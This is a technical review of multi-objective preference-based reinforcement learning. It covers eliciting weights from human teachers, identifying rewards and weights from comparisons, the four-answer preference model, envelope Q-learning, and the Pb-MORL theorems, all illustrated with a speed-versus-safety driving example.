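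The result also depends on how the analyst asks for the weights. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Monat reports the index for each.

| Method | What the person does | Range sensitivity (1 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Says how important each attribute is | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | Compares the change from worst to best on each attribute | 0.62 |
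| Trade-off | Says how much of one attribute would make up for a loss on another | 0.63 to 0.78 |

A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found direct ratings less sensitive to attribute range than swing and trade-off weights. *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making* (Weber and Borcherding, 1993) surveyed what influences such judgements. Monat says it advised analysts against methods based on importance ratings, a conclusion he considers unfounded. He thinks people have stable ideas of importance and that analysts should change the scales instead.

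The participants in these studies had to produce weights, whereas a preference teacher is given weights and applies them. The findings therefore apply to preference teachers only by analogy, but they still suggest two things about stated weights.

Fischer found that people respond most to the amounts at stake when they make trade-off judgements, such as comparing a fast clip with a safe one. This is encouraging, but Fischer also found that people put more weight on the most important attribute in trade-off judgements than in direct ratings or swing weights. A teacher with the same tendency would make a milder version of the largest-weight error.

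The second is that a teacher's reading of the weights may drift as the clips change. Suppose the teacher takes each weight to refer to the full range of returns in the clips, and the first clips have speed returns from 0 to 3 and safety returns from 0 to 4. At (0.4, 0.6), A leads B by 0.4 × 2/3 − 0.6 × 1/4, which is about 0.12. Later the agent drives more carefully, and the safety returns run only from 2 to 4. Each point of safety now covers half the range instead of a quarter, so if the teacher saw A and B again, B would lead by about 0.03. The teacher would then give opposite answers to the same question, which violates consistency.

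Someone who always thought of safety on the same scale, from a crash to a wide gap, would not have this problem. Decision analysts rescale the attributes for each set of options, so they treat insensitivity to range as a bias. In preference learning, the units of the reward stay fixed, so complete insensitivity would be an advantage. An average index of 0.34 suggests that people fall between complete insensitivity and full adjustment to the range.

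The drift may be larger for unfamiliar objectives. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron (1991) in which participants' weights changed substantially with range only when the scales were arbitrary and participants could not relate them to anything they knew. The control effort of a simulated robot is perhaps closer to this case than road safety. But Yeung and Soman (2005) found more range sensitivity for attributes that people could evaluate easily, which seems to suggest the opposite.

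### Tying each weight to a range

Swing weighting deals with the vagueness of "important" by tying each weight to a swing, the change in an attribute from its worst level to its best. The analyst sets these levels and asks the person to imagine an option that is worst on every attribute. The person chooses the attribute they would most like to raise to its best level, and that swing gets 100 points. They then rate the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each swing's points by the total to get the weights.

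For driving, the stated levels could be speeds of 80 and 120 km/h and following gaps of half a second and two seconds. If widening the gap gets 100 points and raising the speed gets 50, the weights are 1/3 for speed and 2/3 for safety. These weights compare specific changes in speed and gap, so they have a definite meaning that "safety counts twice as much" lacks.

The same idea could work in reverse for a preference teacher. Before the session, the teacher would watch a slow clip and a fast clip, then a clip with a narrow gap and one with a wide gap. The instruction for (0.4, 0.6) would be to count the whole change from slow to fast two-thirds as much as the whole change from narrow to wide. If the teacher follows it, the learned speed reward will differ between the slow and fast clips by as much as the learned safety reward differs between the narrow and wide ones. A user who later sets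 the weights could watch the same four clips and would then mean the same thing by the weights as the teacher did. Neither Pb-MORL nor LEMUR includes such a step.

It would probably reduce the problem but not remove it. Fischer's swing weights reached only 0.62 on the index, and with the weights Monat gives for that value, the cheapest car in his example still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

Monat prefers to let people set the ends of each scale from their own experience and then state importance in the ordinary way. This may be more natural for one person making one decision. But when one person teaches and another sets the weights, each would have their own idea of the worst and best levels, so shared clips seem safer.

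An experimenter could also test whether people use such weights coherently. Von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding had 200 people weight the attributes of nuclear waste sites using four methods, including swing weighting, and checked whether the rankings and numerical answers from each method agreed.

### When the teacher cannot compare

LEMUR's human teachers could call two clips equally good or skip a pair they found incomparable, but Mu and colleagues don't let their teacher skip. A stated weight makes every pair comparable in principle, so a teacher who can't decide has failed to work out the weighted sums.

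This is correct if the teacher's values are a weighted sum. But the stated weights don't help a teacher who can't tell from the video how close the cars are. They also don't help someone who thinks no gain in speed could make up for a crash, because that person doesn't judge by a weighted sum.

Teachers who are allowed to skip pairs presumably do so most often when one clip is faster and the other is safer, but the learner needs those pairs to find how much of one objective makes up for a loss in the other.

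Stated weights let the learner recover some of this information. Suppose the teacher skips the running pair at (0.4, 0.6), where A leads by only 0.2. The learner can ask again at (0.8, 0.2), where A leads by 1.4, and at (0.1, 0.9), where B leads by 0.7. These questions are easier, and the answers place the flip point between speed weights of 0.1 and 0.8. Further questions can narrow this range until the teacher starts to skip again. If the teacher skips only between speed weights of 0.25 and 0.45, the learner can infer that the gain in speed is worth between 1.2 and 3 times the loss in safety.

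If a teacher skips at every weighting except (1, 0) and (0, 1), they are probably rejecting any trade-off between the two objectives. Recording those skips as ties would train the learner to treat the two segments as equal on both objectives, whereas under Drago and colleagues' four-answer model they would count as evidence of conflict.

### Models as teachers

A model doesn't get tired, so it could answer the thousands of questions that Pb-MORL requires in each round. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) used LIV, a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to label pairs of segments for a simulated robot arm. LIV scores how closely each video frame matches a description such as "Open a door with a revolving joint." They added up the scores over each 50-step segment and labeled the segment with the higher total as preferred.

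Robots trained only on the model's labels had no meaningful success on five tasks with doors, drawers and windows. Ghosh and colleagues then added human answers. Their method keeps a label from the model when it roughly matches the reward network's prediction, reverses the label when the two strongly conflict, and sends some of the pairs in between to a person. The human answers also train two small layers added to the vision-language model. With 1,000 human answers, the robots did as well as robots trained by PEBBLE on 2,000. When the model had already been adapted to a related task, 500 were enough.

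LIV dates from 2023, and its failure without human help is weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026. The experiment also doesn't test stated weights, because the model received one task description and no weights for separate criteria.

A judge that misread weights would be harder to correct than one that made random mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues found that filtering the labels without human answers amplified the model's errors, because the reward network had learned from the same poor labels. A judge that always followed the largest weight would make systematic errors, which a reward network could largely learn, so a filter based on disagreement would let most of them through. But this failure is easy to test for when the judge is a model. An experimenter could ask about each of many conflicting pairs at twenty weightings and see whether the weighting at which the judge's preference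 flips differs from pair to pair.

A designer could also have the model score each segment separately for "driving fast" and "keeping a safe distance", and have a program apply the weights exactly. The exchange rate between speed and safety would then depend on the scales of the model's scores. Suppose A scores 0.02 higher than B for speed and 0.10 lower for safety. The preference would flip at a speed weight of 0.10/0.12, or 0.83, instead of 1/3, only because scores for one description vary more than scores for the other. A few human answers at mixed weights could correct the scales, as they could for single-objective questions, but only if the people answering can judge by a stated weighting.

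## Can the weights be recovered when nobody states them?

People who struggle to judge by someone else's weights can still say which of two segments they prefer. Their answers then follow their own weights, which the learner can infer if it already knows the rewards. If it knows neither the weights nor the rewards, comparisons can't determine either unless something else fixes what each objective means.

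### Comparisons when the rewards are known

Suppose a car already measures its speed and its distance from other vehicles, and its designers have turned both into rewards. The learner can then compute **D** for any pair of segments. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of "A" are still **w**·**D**, but now **w** is unknown. The learner can estimate it with ordinary logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of known numbers.

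If a user prefers A to B 62% of the time, the log-odds are 0.5. With **D** = (2, −1), this means 2*w*₁ − *w*₂ = 0.5. The weights sum to one, so both are 0.5.

That calculation takes the user's consistency for granted. A more decisive user with the same weights might have log-odds of 1.5, and the same equation would then give speed a weight of 0.83. A second pair prevents the mistake. Let *b* stand for the user's decisiveness, so that the log-odds are *b***w**·**D**. For segments B and C, where **D** is (1, −2), this user's log-odds are −1.5. The two equations are

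2*bw*₁ − *bw*₂ = 1.5

*bw*₁ − 2*bw*₂ = −1.5

and their solution is *bw*₁ = *bw*₂ = 1.5. Since the weights sum to one, *b* must be 3 and each weight 0.5. The same steps work for *m* objectives if the return differences span the space, meaning that *m* of them are linearly independent.

Each answer from a perfect user reveals less. Preferring A to B shows only that speed has more than 1/3 of the weight. If the same user also prefers C to B, the speed weight is below 2/3, and if they prefer A to C, it is above 1/2. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer about a conflicting pair cuts it along a straight line and rules out one side. With four objectives, the weights form a tetrahedron and the cut is a plane.

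To narrow the range further, the learner needs a pair whose flip point falls inside it. Segments A, B and C offer no such pair.

### Comparing whole policies

In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) get around this limit by asking the user to compare two policies that the learner can adjust. The learner knows the environment and the vector-valued reward. The user answers "indistinguishable" if the policies' weighted values differ by no more than a small amount ε, and otherwise always picks the better one.

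In the driving example from the first section, the fast policy has a return of (30, 10) and the safe policy (10, 20). A user with hidden weights (0.6, 0.4) values them at 22 and 14, so the fast policy wins the first comparison and becomes the benchmark. The learner then dilutes this policy by having the car follow it with probability α and otherwise stay parked, which earns nothing on either objective. The learner uses a halving search to find the α at which the user values the diluted policy and the safe one equally.

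| α | Value of the diluted fast policy | Answer, with the safe policy worth 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | Safe policy |
| 0.75 | 16.5 | Diluted fast policy |
| 0.625 | 13.75 | Indistinguishable, if ε is 0.3 |

The learner now solves 0.625 × (30*w*₁ + 10*w*₂) = 10*w*₁ + 20*w*₂ and finds a speed weight of 0.61, close to the true 0.6.

With more objectives, the learner repeats the search for several policies whose return vectors are linearly independent. It picks each new policy so that its return vector extends as far as possible in a direction the earlier ones don't cover, because nearly parallel vectors would magnify small errors. The number of questions grows in proportion to *m* log(*m*/ε), so higher precision takes few extra questions.

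The guarantee on the result is weaker. Shao and colleagues prove that the final policy falls short of the user's best policy by at most a constant times *m*^(13/6) ε^(1/3), if the learner chooses one suitable threshold in advance. Because of the cube root, making this bound ten times smaller requires a user who can notice differences a thousand times smaller. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better bound exists.

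Users can't judge a policy from a table of states and actions, so the learner shows them at most *m* + 1 runs, each with a probability, whose average return, weighted by those probabilities, exactly equals the policy's. For example, a user might compare a route to the airport that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise with a subway ride that always takes an hour. A random sample of runs is simpler to produce, but it might contain no crashes, leaving a user who cares only about safety with no basis for judging the policy.

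The search relies on error-free answers, and a wrong answer would cause the same kind of error as in the halving search for a flip point. It also relies on the user valuing a chance of an outcome in proportion to its probability. Someone who dislikes gambling may value a 62.5% chance of a fast trip at less than 0.625 of the trip's value, and the learner would then put too little weight on speed.

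### Fitting weights to a person

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) estimates weights for a robot that moves through simulated houses. The robot might have to find an object at midnight without waking a child, or find it quickly for someone in a hurry. For time efficiency, house exploration and safety, the paper suggests weights of (0, 0.3, 0.7) in the first case and (1, 0, 0) in the second. The researchers first trained one policy that takes the weights as an input, using randomly drawn weights, and then froze it, so adapting the robot to a new user requires estimating at most five weights.

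Users could compare two runs, demonstrate the task, or describe what they wanted in words. ChatGPT turned these descriptions into weights with the help of six worked examples. Comparisons gave the best results. They were modeled with the Bradley-Terry likelihood, and users could skip pairs they couldn't tell apart.

Hwang and colleagues also let users compare two groups of runs, each produced under a single weighting. In their tests with people, this was 17.8% more effective than comparing single runs, probably because a single run depends on luck as well as on the weights. A robot that usually avoids furniture may bump into a chair in the one video the user sees, but a group of videos makes its usual behaviour easier to recognise.

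Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training policies for every weighting before asking the user wastes computation, because most policies on the Pareto front will not suit a given user. Their method starts with a rough set of varied policies, then alternates between asking the user about their preferences and improving the policies that fit the user's answers.

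Hu, Luo and Li (2026), in a later paper with the same title, ask the user to compare pairs of candidate behaviours during training. They report that a simulated four-legged robot trained this way ran more naturally and energy-efficiently than with existing methods. They also tested their method against eight other algorithms on seven simulated control tasks and on the design of a system of small power grids. Asking during training makes sense for one user with stable wishes. If many users will share the robot, Hwang and colleagues' policy has to be trained only once.

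A weighted sum may also misdescribe what a person wants. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) model the user's judgement as a utility function of the whole return vector, with random noise added to each option's utility. Such a function could describe someone who would not accept a crash for any gain in speed. They also favour comparisons over scores, arguing that nobody naturally says they like a film "0.4 much" and that such numbers change with mood.

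### When the rewards are unknown as well

All these methods start from known rewards. When the rewards are unknown, different sets of weights and rewards can fit the same answers perfectly. For example, the brisk and cautious teachers from the discussion of LEMUR have weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). When they compare A and B, their log-odds are 1.4 and −0.4. The table gives three explanations for these log-odds.

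| | Brisk teacher's weights | Cautious teacher's weights | **D** for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | (2, −1) |
| First alternative | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.4, −0.4) |
| Second alternative | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | (2.75, −1.75) |

Every row gives log-odds of exactly 1.4 and −0.4. In the first alternative, each teacher cares about only one objective, but each objective is a mixture of speed and safety.

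The general rule uses the same algebra as a teacher's linear misreading of the weights. Multiply every teacher's weight vector by an invertible matrix *C*, and multiply every return difference by the inverse of *C*ᵀ. Then

(*C***w**)·((*C*ᵀ)⁻¹**D**) = **w**·**D**,

so no answer changes, whatever the number of teachers or pairs. Requiring weights to be non-negative and to sum to one excludes some matrices, but all three rows of the table meet both requirements. More teachers don't help either. A third teacher with equal weights would have log-odds of 0.5 in every row.

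The answers still determine each teacher's log-odds for every pair, and therefore what each teacher wants and what a compromise between them would be. If a learner needs only this, it can use each teacher's satisfaction as an objective in place of speed and safety. Drago and colleagues report that Bahlous-Boldi and others (2025) do this with groups of annotators.

A user who sets weights on the objectives themselves needs the right row. Suppose someone asks for weights of (0.25, 0.75). B beats A by 0.25 with the true rewards, but A beats B by 0.05 with the rewards of the first alternative.

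### What can fix the meaning of the objectives

The ambiguity disappears if the weights are stated, because only **D** is then unknown, or if the rewards for every objective are known, because only **w** is then unknown.

Knowing the reward for one objective is not enough to recover the weights. Suppose the learner can measure speed, which gives *D*₁ = 2, but has to infer safety. It could still arrive at *D*₂ = −0.4, with weights of (0.75, 0.25) for the brisk teacher and (0, 1) for the cautious one, because these values give the same log-odds as before, 1.4 and −0.4. The inferred "safety" would then be a mixture of four parts safety and one part speed.

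A pair of cars known to be equally safe would expose the error. If one car is faster by 2, the true difference is (2, 0), but the mixed version of safety would differ by 0.4. One such pair is enough here because only one number was left undetermined.

A teacher known to care about a single objective also helps. If a teacher judges only speed, their answers reveal *D*₁ for each pair, as a speedometer would. With one such teacher for each objective, the learner can recover the whole reward and then infer the other teachers' weights by regression. However, if the single-objective teachers differ in how decisive they are, the exchange rate between the objectives will be wrong, as it was for single-objective questions.

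LEMUR avoids this problem by taking its teachers' profiles as input. Someone therefore has to find out each teacher's weights before learning starts.

### A fourth answer

Drago and colleagues ask how much a learner can find out from a single expert who gets no weights and can answer "A", "B", "indifferent" or "incomparable". They cite evidence that refusing to choose can be reasonable. In experiments by Tversky and Shafir (1992), people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted. Costa-Gomes and others (2022) found that people who were free to defer made more consistent choices.

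The model makes each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. These are the scores in full.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A | ½(*D*₁ + … + *D*ₘ) |
| B | −½(*D*₁ + … + *D*ₘ) |
| Indifferent | α |
| Incomparable | *g* × spread of **D** + β |

The constant α sets how readily the expert calls a tie and is unrelated to the α of the diluted policy. The parameter β sets how readily the expert says "incomparable" regardless of the pair, and *g* sets how strongly the expert reacts to conflict.

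The spread is the length of the vector left after subtracting the average difference from each component. For (2, −1) the average is 0.5, the remainder is (1.5, −1.5), and the spread is 2.12. The next table uses α = 0.5, β = 0 and *g* = 0.5.

| Pair | **D** | A | B | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, −1) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| A and C | (3, −3) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
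| A is better on both | (2, 1) | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Equal on both | (0, 0) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

No weights appear in the scores. When the expert chooses, the choice depends on the unweighted sum of the objectives, so any weights are part of the rewards' scale. If an expert cared twice as much about speed, the learned speed rewards would be twice as large. The method therefore fixes the weights by convention rather than estimating them.

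With one objective, the spread is always zero. If we also remove the answer "incomparable", the model becomes a 1970 extension of Bradley-Terry that allows ties. If we remove ties too, it becomes Bradley-Terry.

Suppose A is faster by 2 and the segments are equally safe. The score for "A" is 1, and the score for "incomparable" is 1.41*g*. If *g* were 1, the expert would call the pair incomparable more often than choose A, although A is better on one objective and no worse on the other. Drago and colleagues show that *g* must be below 0.71 to prevent this with two objectives. With three, the upper limit is 0.61, and *g* must be above 0.31 so that "incomparable" is not too rare when the objectives conflict strongly. With four or more, no value of *g* meets both requirements.

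The model also treats "incomparable" as a sign that the objectives conflict. If an expert gives that answer because the video is unclear, the objectives would seem further apart than they are. The exception is when this happens equally often for all pairs, because β can then account for it.

### Why the loss cannot be convex

The earlier sketch of this result did not rule out a convex loss for "incomparable" if that answer had the same probability everywhere on the line between two opposite conflicts. The full proof rules this out, and it applies to any model of the four answers that makes "incomparable" the most likely answer at both ends of the line and "indifferent" the most likely in the middle.

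1. A convex function that approaches a finite limit at both ends of a line has to be constant. "Incomparable" is the most likely of four answers at each end, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss is finite. If the loss is convex, the probability must therefore be some constant *p*.
2. In the middle, "indifferent" is more likely than "incomparable", so *p* is below 1/2.
3. The probability of "indifferent" must fall to zero at both ends. If it approached a positive limit at one end, convexity would allow it only to rise on the way there, and it would end up above *p*.
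4. At each end, "A" and "B" therefore share the remaining 1 − *p*. Neither can exceed *p*, so each has a probability of at least 1 − 2*p*, which is positive. By the argument of step 1, both probabilities are constant too.
5. Three constant probabilities that sum to one at the ends also sum to one in the middle. That leaves nothing for "indifferent", which was supposed to be the most likely answer there.

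In practice, a search for the best fit may stop at a local optimum. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error in the predicted answers by two terms. The first shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The second is proportional to how often the expert says "incomparable", and more answers don't reduce it. This is a problem because the pairs on which the objectives conflict are the ones that can distinguish them. Drago and colleagues also give a procedure for two objectives that finds the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems, but the case of three objectives remains open.

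*Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, an earlier master's thesis by Bianconi, one of the same researchers, contained the negative result. It also proposed three models that strike different balances between meeting all the requirements and being easy to fit.

### What the four answers determine

Even the best fit doesn't fully determine the reward. The identifiability theorem of Drago and colleagues assumes unlimited answers, rewards that are linear in known features, and pairs that vary enough. The learner can then recover the sum of the objectives exactly, along with α and β. It can't recover *g*, because doubling *g* and halving every spread leaves all the scores unchanged. It therefore has to fix *g* at some value *g*₀, which multiplies the recovered differences between the objectives by an unknown conflict scale, *c* = *g*/*g*₀.

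For two objectives, the only other uncertainty is which objective is which. With *c* = 0.5, the true difference (2, −1) keeps its average of 0.5, and its remainder shrinks from (1.5, −1.5) to (0.75, −0.75). The learner therefore learns (1.25, −0.25) or, with the labels swapped, (−0.25, 1.25).

For three or more objectives, the uncountably many rotations mentioned earlier also remain possible, as do reflections.

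These changes distort the weights that a user asks for. If the labels are right, asking for **w** on the learned reward is the same as asking for

**w̃** = (½, ½) + *c*(**w** − (½, ½))

on the true one. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the user asks for (0.9, 0.1). The speed weight is 0.4 above one half, and half of that excess survives, so the policy actually follows weights of (0.7, 0.3). The running pair confirms this. A's lead is 0.9 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 1.1 on the learned reward, and 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 on the true one.

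Even a request for speed alone produces true weights of only 0.75 on speed and 0.25 on safety. If the labels are swapped, the same request puts 0.75 on safety.

With two objectives, the resulting policies are still guaranteed to be on the Pareto front as long as *c* is at most 1. At *c* = 1.5, a request for (0.9, 0.1) becomes (1.1, −0.1), which rewards the car for being unsafe. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend a *g*₀ at least as large as the expert's *g*. If the expert never tends to call two segments incomparable when one is at least as good on every objective, *g* is at most 0.71, so *g*₀ = 0.71 is a safe choice for two objectives.

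With three objectives, recovery can go wrong even when *c* is 1, because one of the permitted rotations, by 180 degrees, reverses the differences between objectives. A user who asks for (1, 0, 0), meaning speed alone, then gets true weights of (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), and the car earns reward for being slow. Equal weights are always safe because the sum is known, and weights close to equal are safe too. For weights farther from equal, Drago and colleagues guarantee only approximate Pareto optimality. By their formula, in the worst case with *c* = 1, another policy could be better on every objective by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective.

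A few questions with stated weights would resolve most of this ambiguity. With two objectives, the log-odds for the running pair at weights (1, 0) are 2. Comparing this with the learned values of 1.25 and −0.25 shows both which objective is speed and that *c* is 0.5. Drago and colleagues agree that stated weights supply exactly the information their comparisons lack, but they object to the burden on the expert, who has to put numbers on the objectives and then combine them. A mixed design, with stated weights in only a few questions, would keep that burden small.

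### Weights from demonstrations

People can also show what they want by doing the task instead of comparing segments. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common model of demonstrations, makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The log-odds of demonstrating route A rather than route B are then **w**·**D**, the same expression as for a comparison. The matrix argument therefore applies to demonstrations too, so recovering the weights still requires known rewards or features.

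Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use this model for several experts who share known features and a set of forbidden states but have private weights. The routes aren't labelled by expert. The learner starts with a guess at each expert type's weights and computes how likely each route is to have come from each type. It refits the weights with those probabilities, adds forbidden states that make the observed routes more likely, and repeats. The number of types must be set in advance.

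In the main test, two simulated experts crossed a grid of 36 squares. One liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. From ten routes by each expert, the learner inferred that each strongly liked its preferred terrain and disliked the other. It also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because neither expert had visited them.

It is less clear how much the routes revealed about two separate sets of weights. Shah and colleagues refitted the model with a single expert type and compared the two versions over 50 random datasets. The average log-likelihood per route was −203.73 with one type and −203.70 with two, a difference they call statistically significant. If each dataset had twenty routes, as in the main test, a typical dataset was only about twice as likely under the two-type model as under the one-type model, even though the two-type model had an extra set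 of weights to fit.

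## Do policies trained on the recovered reward make the right trade-offs?

A car trained on an accurate reward for speed and safety can still drive badly at the weights a user chooses. Training may fail to find the best policy for those weights, or the user may want a compromise that isn't optimal under any weighted sum of speed and safety.

### One network for every weighting

Training a separate policy for each weighting would repeat a lot of work, because similar weightings usually need similar driving. Pb-MORL trains a single network for all weightings with envelope Q-learning (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019, *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*).

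Ordinary Q-learning estimates one number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each state and action. This is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. In the envelope version, the network takes a state and a weight vector **w** as input and outputs a vector **Q**(*s*, *a*, **w**) for each action, with one expected return per objective. The agent takes the action with the highest **w**·**Q**(*s*, *a*, **w**), apart from some random actions for exploration.

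The network learns from transitions in the replay buffer:

1. The learner draws a batch of transitions and pairs each one with several random weight vectors.
2. For a transition that ends in state *s*′, it computes the network's vectors for *s*′, for every action and every weight vector in the batch.
3. It scores all these vectors under **w**, the weights currently paired with the transition, and selects the highest.
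4. It multiplies the selected vector by γ and adds the transition's reward vector. The result is the target.
5. It adjusts the network to bring **Q**(*s*, *a*, **w**) closer to the target.

The third step distinguishes the method from an older "scalarised" update, which considers only the vectors that the network computed for **w** itself. Suppose the learner is updating the estimate for weights (0.4, 0.6), and the network gives these vectors for the next state.

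| Action | Weights the vector was computed for | Vector (speed, safety) | Score at (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | (0.4, 0.6) | (12, 12) | 12 |
| Follow | (0.4, 0.6) | (10, 14) | 12.4 |
| Overtake | (0.8, 0.2) | (30, 10) | 18 |

The scalarised update selects (10, 14). The envelope update selects (30, 10), which comes from a way of driving that the agent learned while training under a different weighting. If the transition's reward is (1, 0.5), the target is about (30.7, 10.4). Reusing that behaviour requires storing vectors, because the score of 26 that (30, 10) gets at (0.8, 0.2) is not enough to calculate its score at (0.4, 0.6).

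Yang and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to the best achievable weighted return at every weighting, and that each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 229 updates are enough to cut the error to a tenth. The proof covers exact updates of every state, action and weighting at once, so it does not guarantee that a neural network trained on samples will converge.

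Training begins by minimising the squared distance between the network's vector and the target vector, then gradually switches to minimising the difference between their weighted sums. Yang and colleagues found the first loss hard to minimise on its own, because the best policies are discrete and the target can jump from one to another.

With the true rewards, the method worked well on the fruit-tree task, which has 64 leaves at the depth Mu's group later used. Yang and colleagues scored how completely and accurately each method found the optimal leaves, from 0 to 1. The envelope method scored 0.987 and the scalarised method 0.914. Both did worse on a tree with 128 leaves.

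Pairing old transitions with random weights is valid because a transition records what happened on the road, regardless of the agent's goal. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a riskier kind of reuse, in which the learner replaces the requested weights with the trade-off the agent achieved. A simulated hopping robot that falls within a few dozen steps achieves a narrow range of trade-offs whatever weights were requested, so the network trains on a small cluster of weights, a problem that random pairing avoids.

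### Checking that the weights change the driving

A network that receives the weights may still not respond to them, or may respond in the wrong direction. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, point out that the usual measures can miss this.

The most common measure, hypervolume, is the size of the region of returns that the agent's policies match or beat, starting from a chosen reference point. It doesn't depend on which weights lead to which policy. In the first section's example, the fast policy has a return of (30, 10) and the safe one has (10, 20). A faulty car that drives safely when speed has 0.9 of the weight and fast when speed has 0.1 produces the same two returns as a correct car, so it has the same hypervolume.

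Expected utility, another common measure, averages the weighted return over many weightings. Its usual form has the same weakness, because it scores whichever policy in the set is best for each weighting. Mu and colleagues instead score the policy that the agent runs at that weighting. With this change, the faulty car scores 11 instead of 28 when speed has a weight of 0.9.

de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its return. The correlation is 1 if more weight on speed always brings more speed, and −1 for the faulty car.

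### Six policies instead of one

The envelope update compares every action in the next state. This is easy for the highway car, which has five actions, but impossible for a running robot, whose joint forces vary continuously. Adikari and colleagues call envelope Q-learning "structurally inapplicable" to such tasks, and replaced it with LEMUR's own optimiser when they tested Pb-MORL on them. Their claim may be too strong, since Pb-MORL's published algorithm also trains a policy network to choose actions with high weighted values, and this network could replace the exhaustive comparison.

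LEMUR trains a population of six policies, each with its own weights **v** over the teachers. Each policy learns by soft actor-critic, a method for continuous actions that adds a bonus for randomness to the return. The policies share a replay buffer, so a manoeuvre that one policy tries can help train the others. The learner also occasionally transfers network parameters between neighbouring policies.

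The weights start equally spaced. If two teachers have profiles of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the networks have recovered the same reward, the six policies correspond to speed weights of 0.40, 0.44, 0.48, 0.52, 0.56 and 0.60. During training, Pareto simulated annealing adjusts the weights to keep the policies spread along the front. This adjustment made little difference on the running robot, where policies with fixed weights, or with new random weights at every update, earned similar returns.

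A user chooses one of the six policies and can't ask for a weighting in between. The loss from this is usually small. Let **R** be the return of the policy that is best at the user's weights **w**, and **R**′ the return of the nearest available policy, which is best at **w**′. Since **w**′·(**R** − **R**′) cannot be positive, the user's loss satisfies

**w**·(**R** − **R**′) ≤ (**w** − **w**′)·(**R** − **R**′).

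If the policies differ by at most 20 in speed return and 10 in safety return, a speed weight that is off by 0.02 lowers the user's weighted return by at most 0.02 × (20 + 10) = 0.6. This assumes each policy is the best for its own weights.

Blending two trained networks does not produce the missing compromises. Adikari and colleagues trained one policy for each of two teachers and averaged the networks' parameters in various proportions. For each teacher, an equal blend earned only about a third as much reward as an 80/20 blend favoring either policy.

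### What the four theorems claim

Mu and colleagues support Pb-MORL with four theorems, which in plain words are:

- **Theorem 1.** For each weight vector on a grid, keep the policy whose segment no other policy's segment beats. If the segments are long enough, every policy kept is Pareto optimal.
- **Theorem 2.** If the Pareto front is convex, meaning that every policy on it is best at some weighting, this procedure finds the whole front.
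- **Theorem 3.** Questions about one objective at a time are enough to find any Pareto front, convex or not.
- **Theorem 4.** If the learned reward agrees with the teacher about all pairs of segments, of any length, then the policy that maximises the learned return is the best policy by the teacher's standards.

Only Theorem 4 involves a learned reward. In the other three, the teacher compares policies directly, and the procedures go through every policy. An agent with four moves in each of 25 squares has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵, so these theorems describe what comparisons could reveal in principle rather than what Pb-MORL does.

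### How long the segments have to be

In Theorem 1, the teacher judges a whole policy by a segment from its start. This judgement could be wrong if the policy does well during the segment and badly afterwards. If every weighted reward is between −*r*_max and *r*_max, the discounted rewards after the first *H* steps add up to at most γ^H *r*_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value. So if one policy leads another by at least twice this amount after *H* steps, later rewards can't reverse their order.

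Mu and colleagues turn this into a minimum length. If any two segments differ in weighted return by at least δ, it is enough that

*H* ≥ log_γ [δ(1 − γ)/(2*r*_max)].

With γ = 0.99, *r*_max = 1 and δ = 1, the bound is 528 steps, but the experiments used segments of 3 to 10 steps. No choice of δ brings the bound that low. With this discount, if segments are shorter than 69 steps, later rewards could in principle reverse the lead even when one segment has the highest possible reward at every step and the other has the lowest.

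A fixed δ is also hard to justify. A conflicting pair ties at its flip point, so its difference shrinks to zero as the weights approach that point. A finite grid of weights may avoid every flip point, but a finer grid comes closer to them and so requires a smaller δ and longer segments. Each tenfold reduction in δ adds about 229 steps to the required segment length.

The bound doesn't apply when the episode ends within the segment, because no later rewards can reverse the judgement. In the fruit-tree task, for example, the teacher always sees a complete walk. The energy-storage task of Mu and colleagues runs for up to 50 steps and its segments are ten steps long, so most of an episode can fall outside a segment.

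Pb-MORL learns the reward for each step from short segments, and Q-learning adds up the long-term consequences, so the teacher doesn't need to judge whole policies. If a car gains speed for three steps and crashes on the sixth, the learner can still find out how bad the crash is from another segment that contains one. The 528-step bound therefore doesn't count against the experiments, though Theorem 1 doesn't support them.

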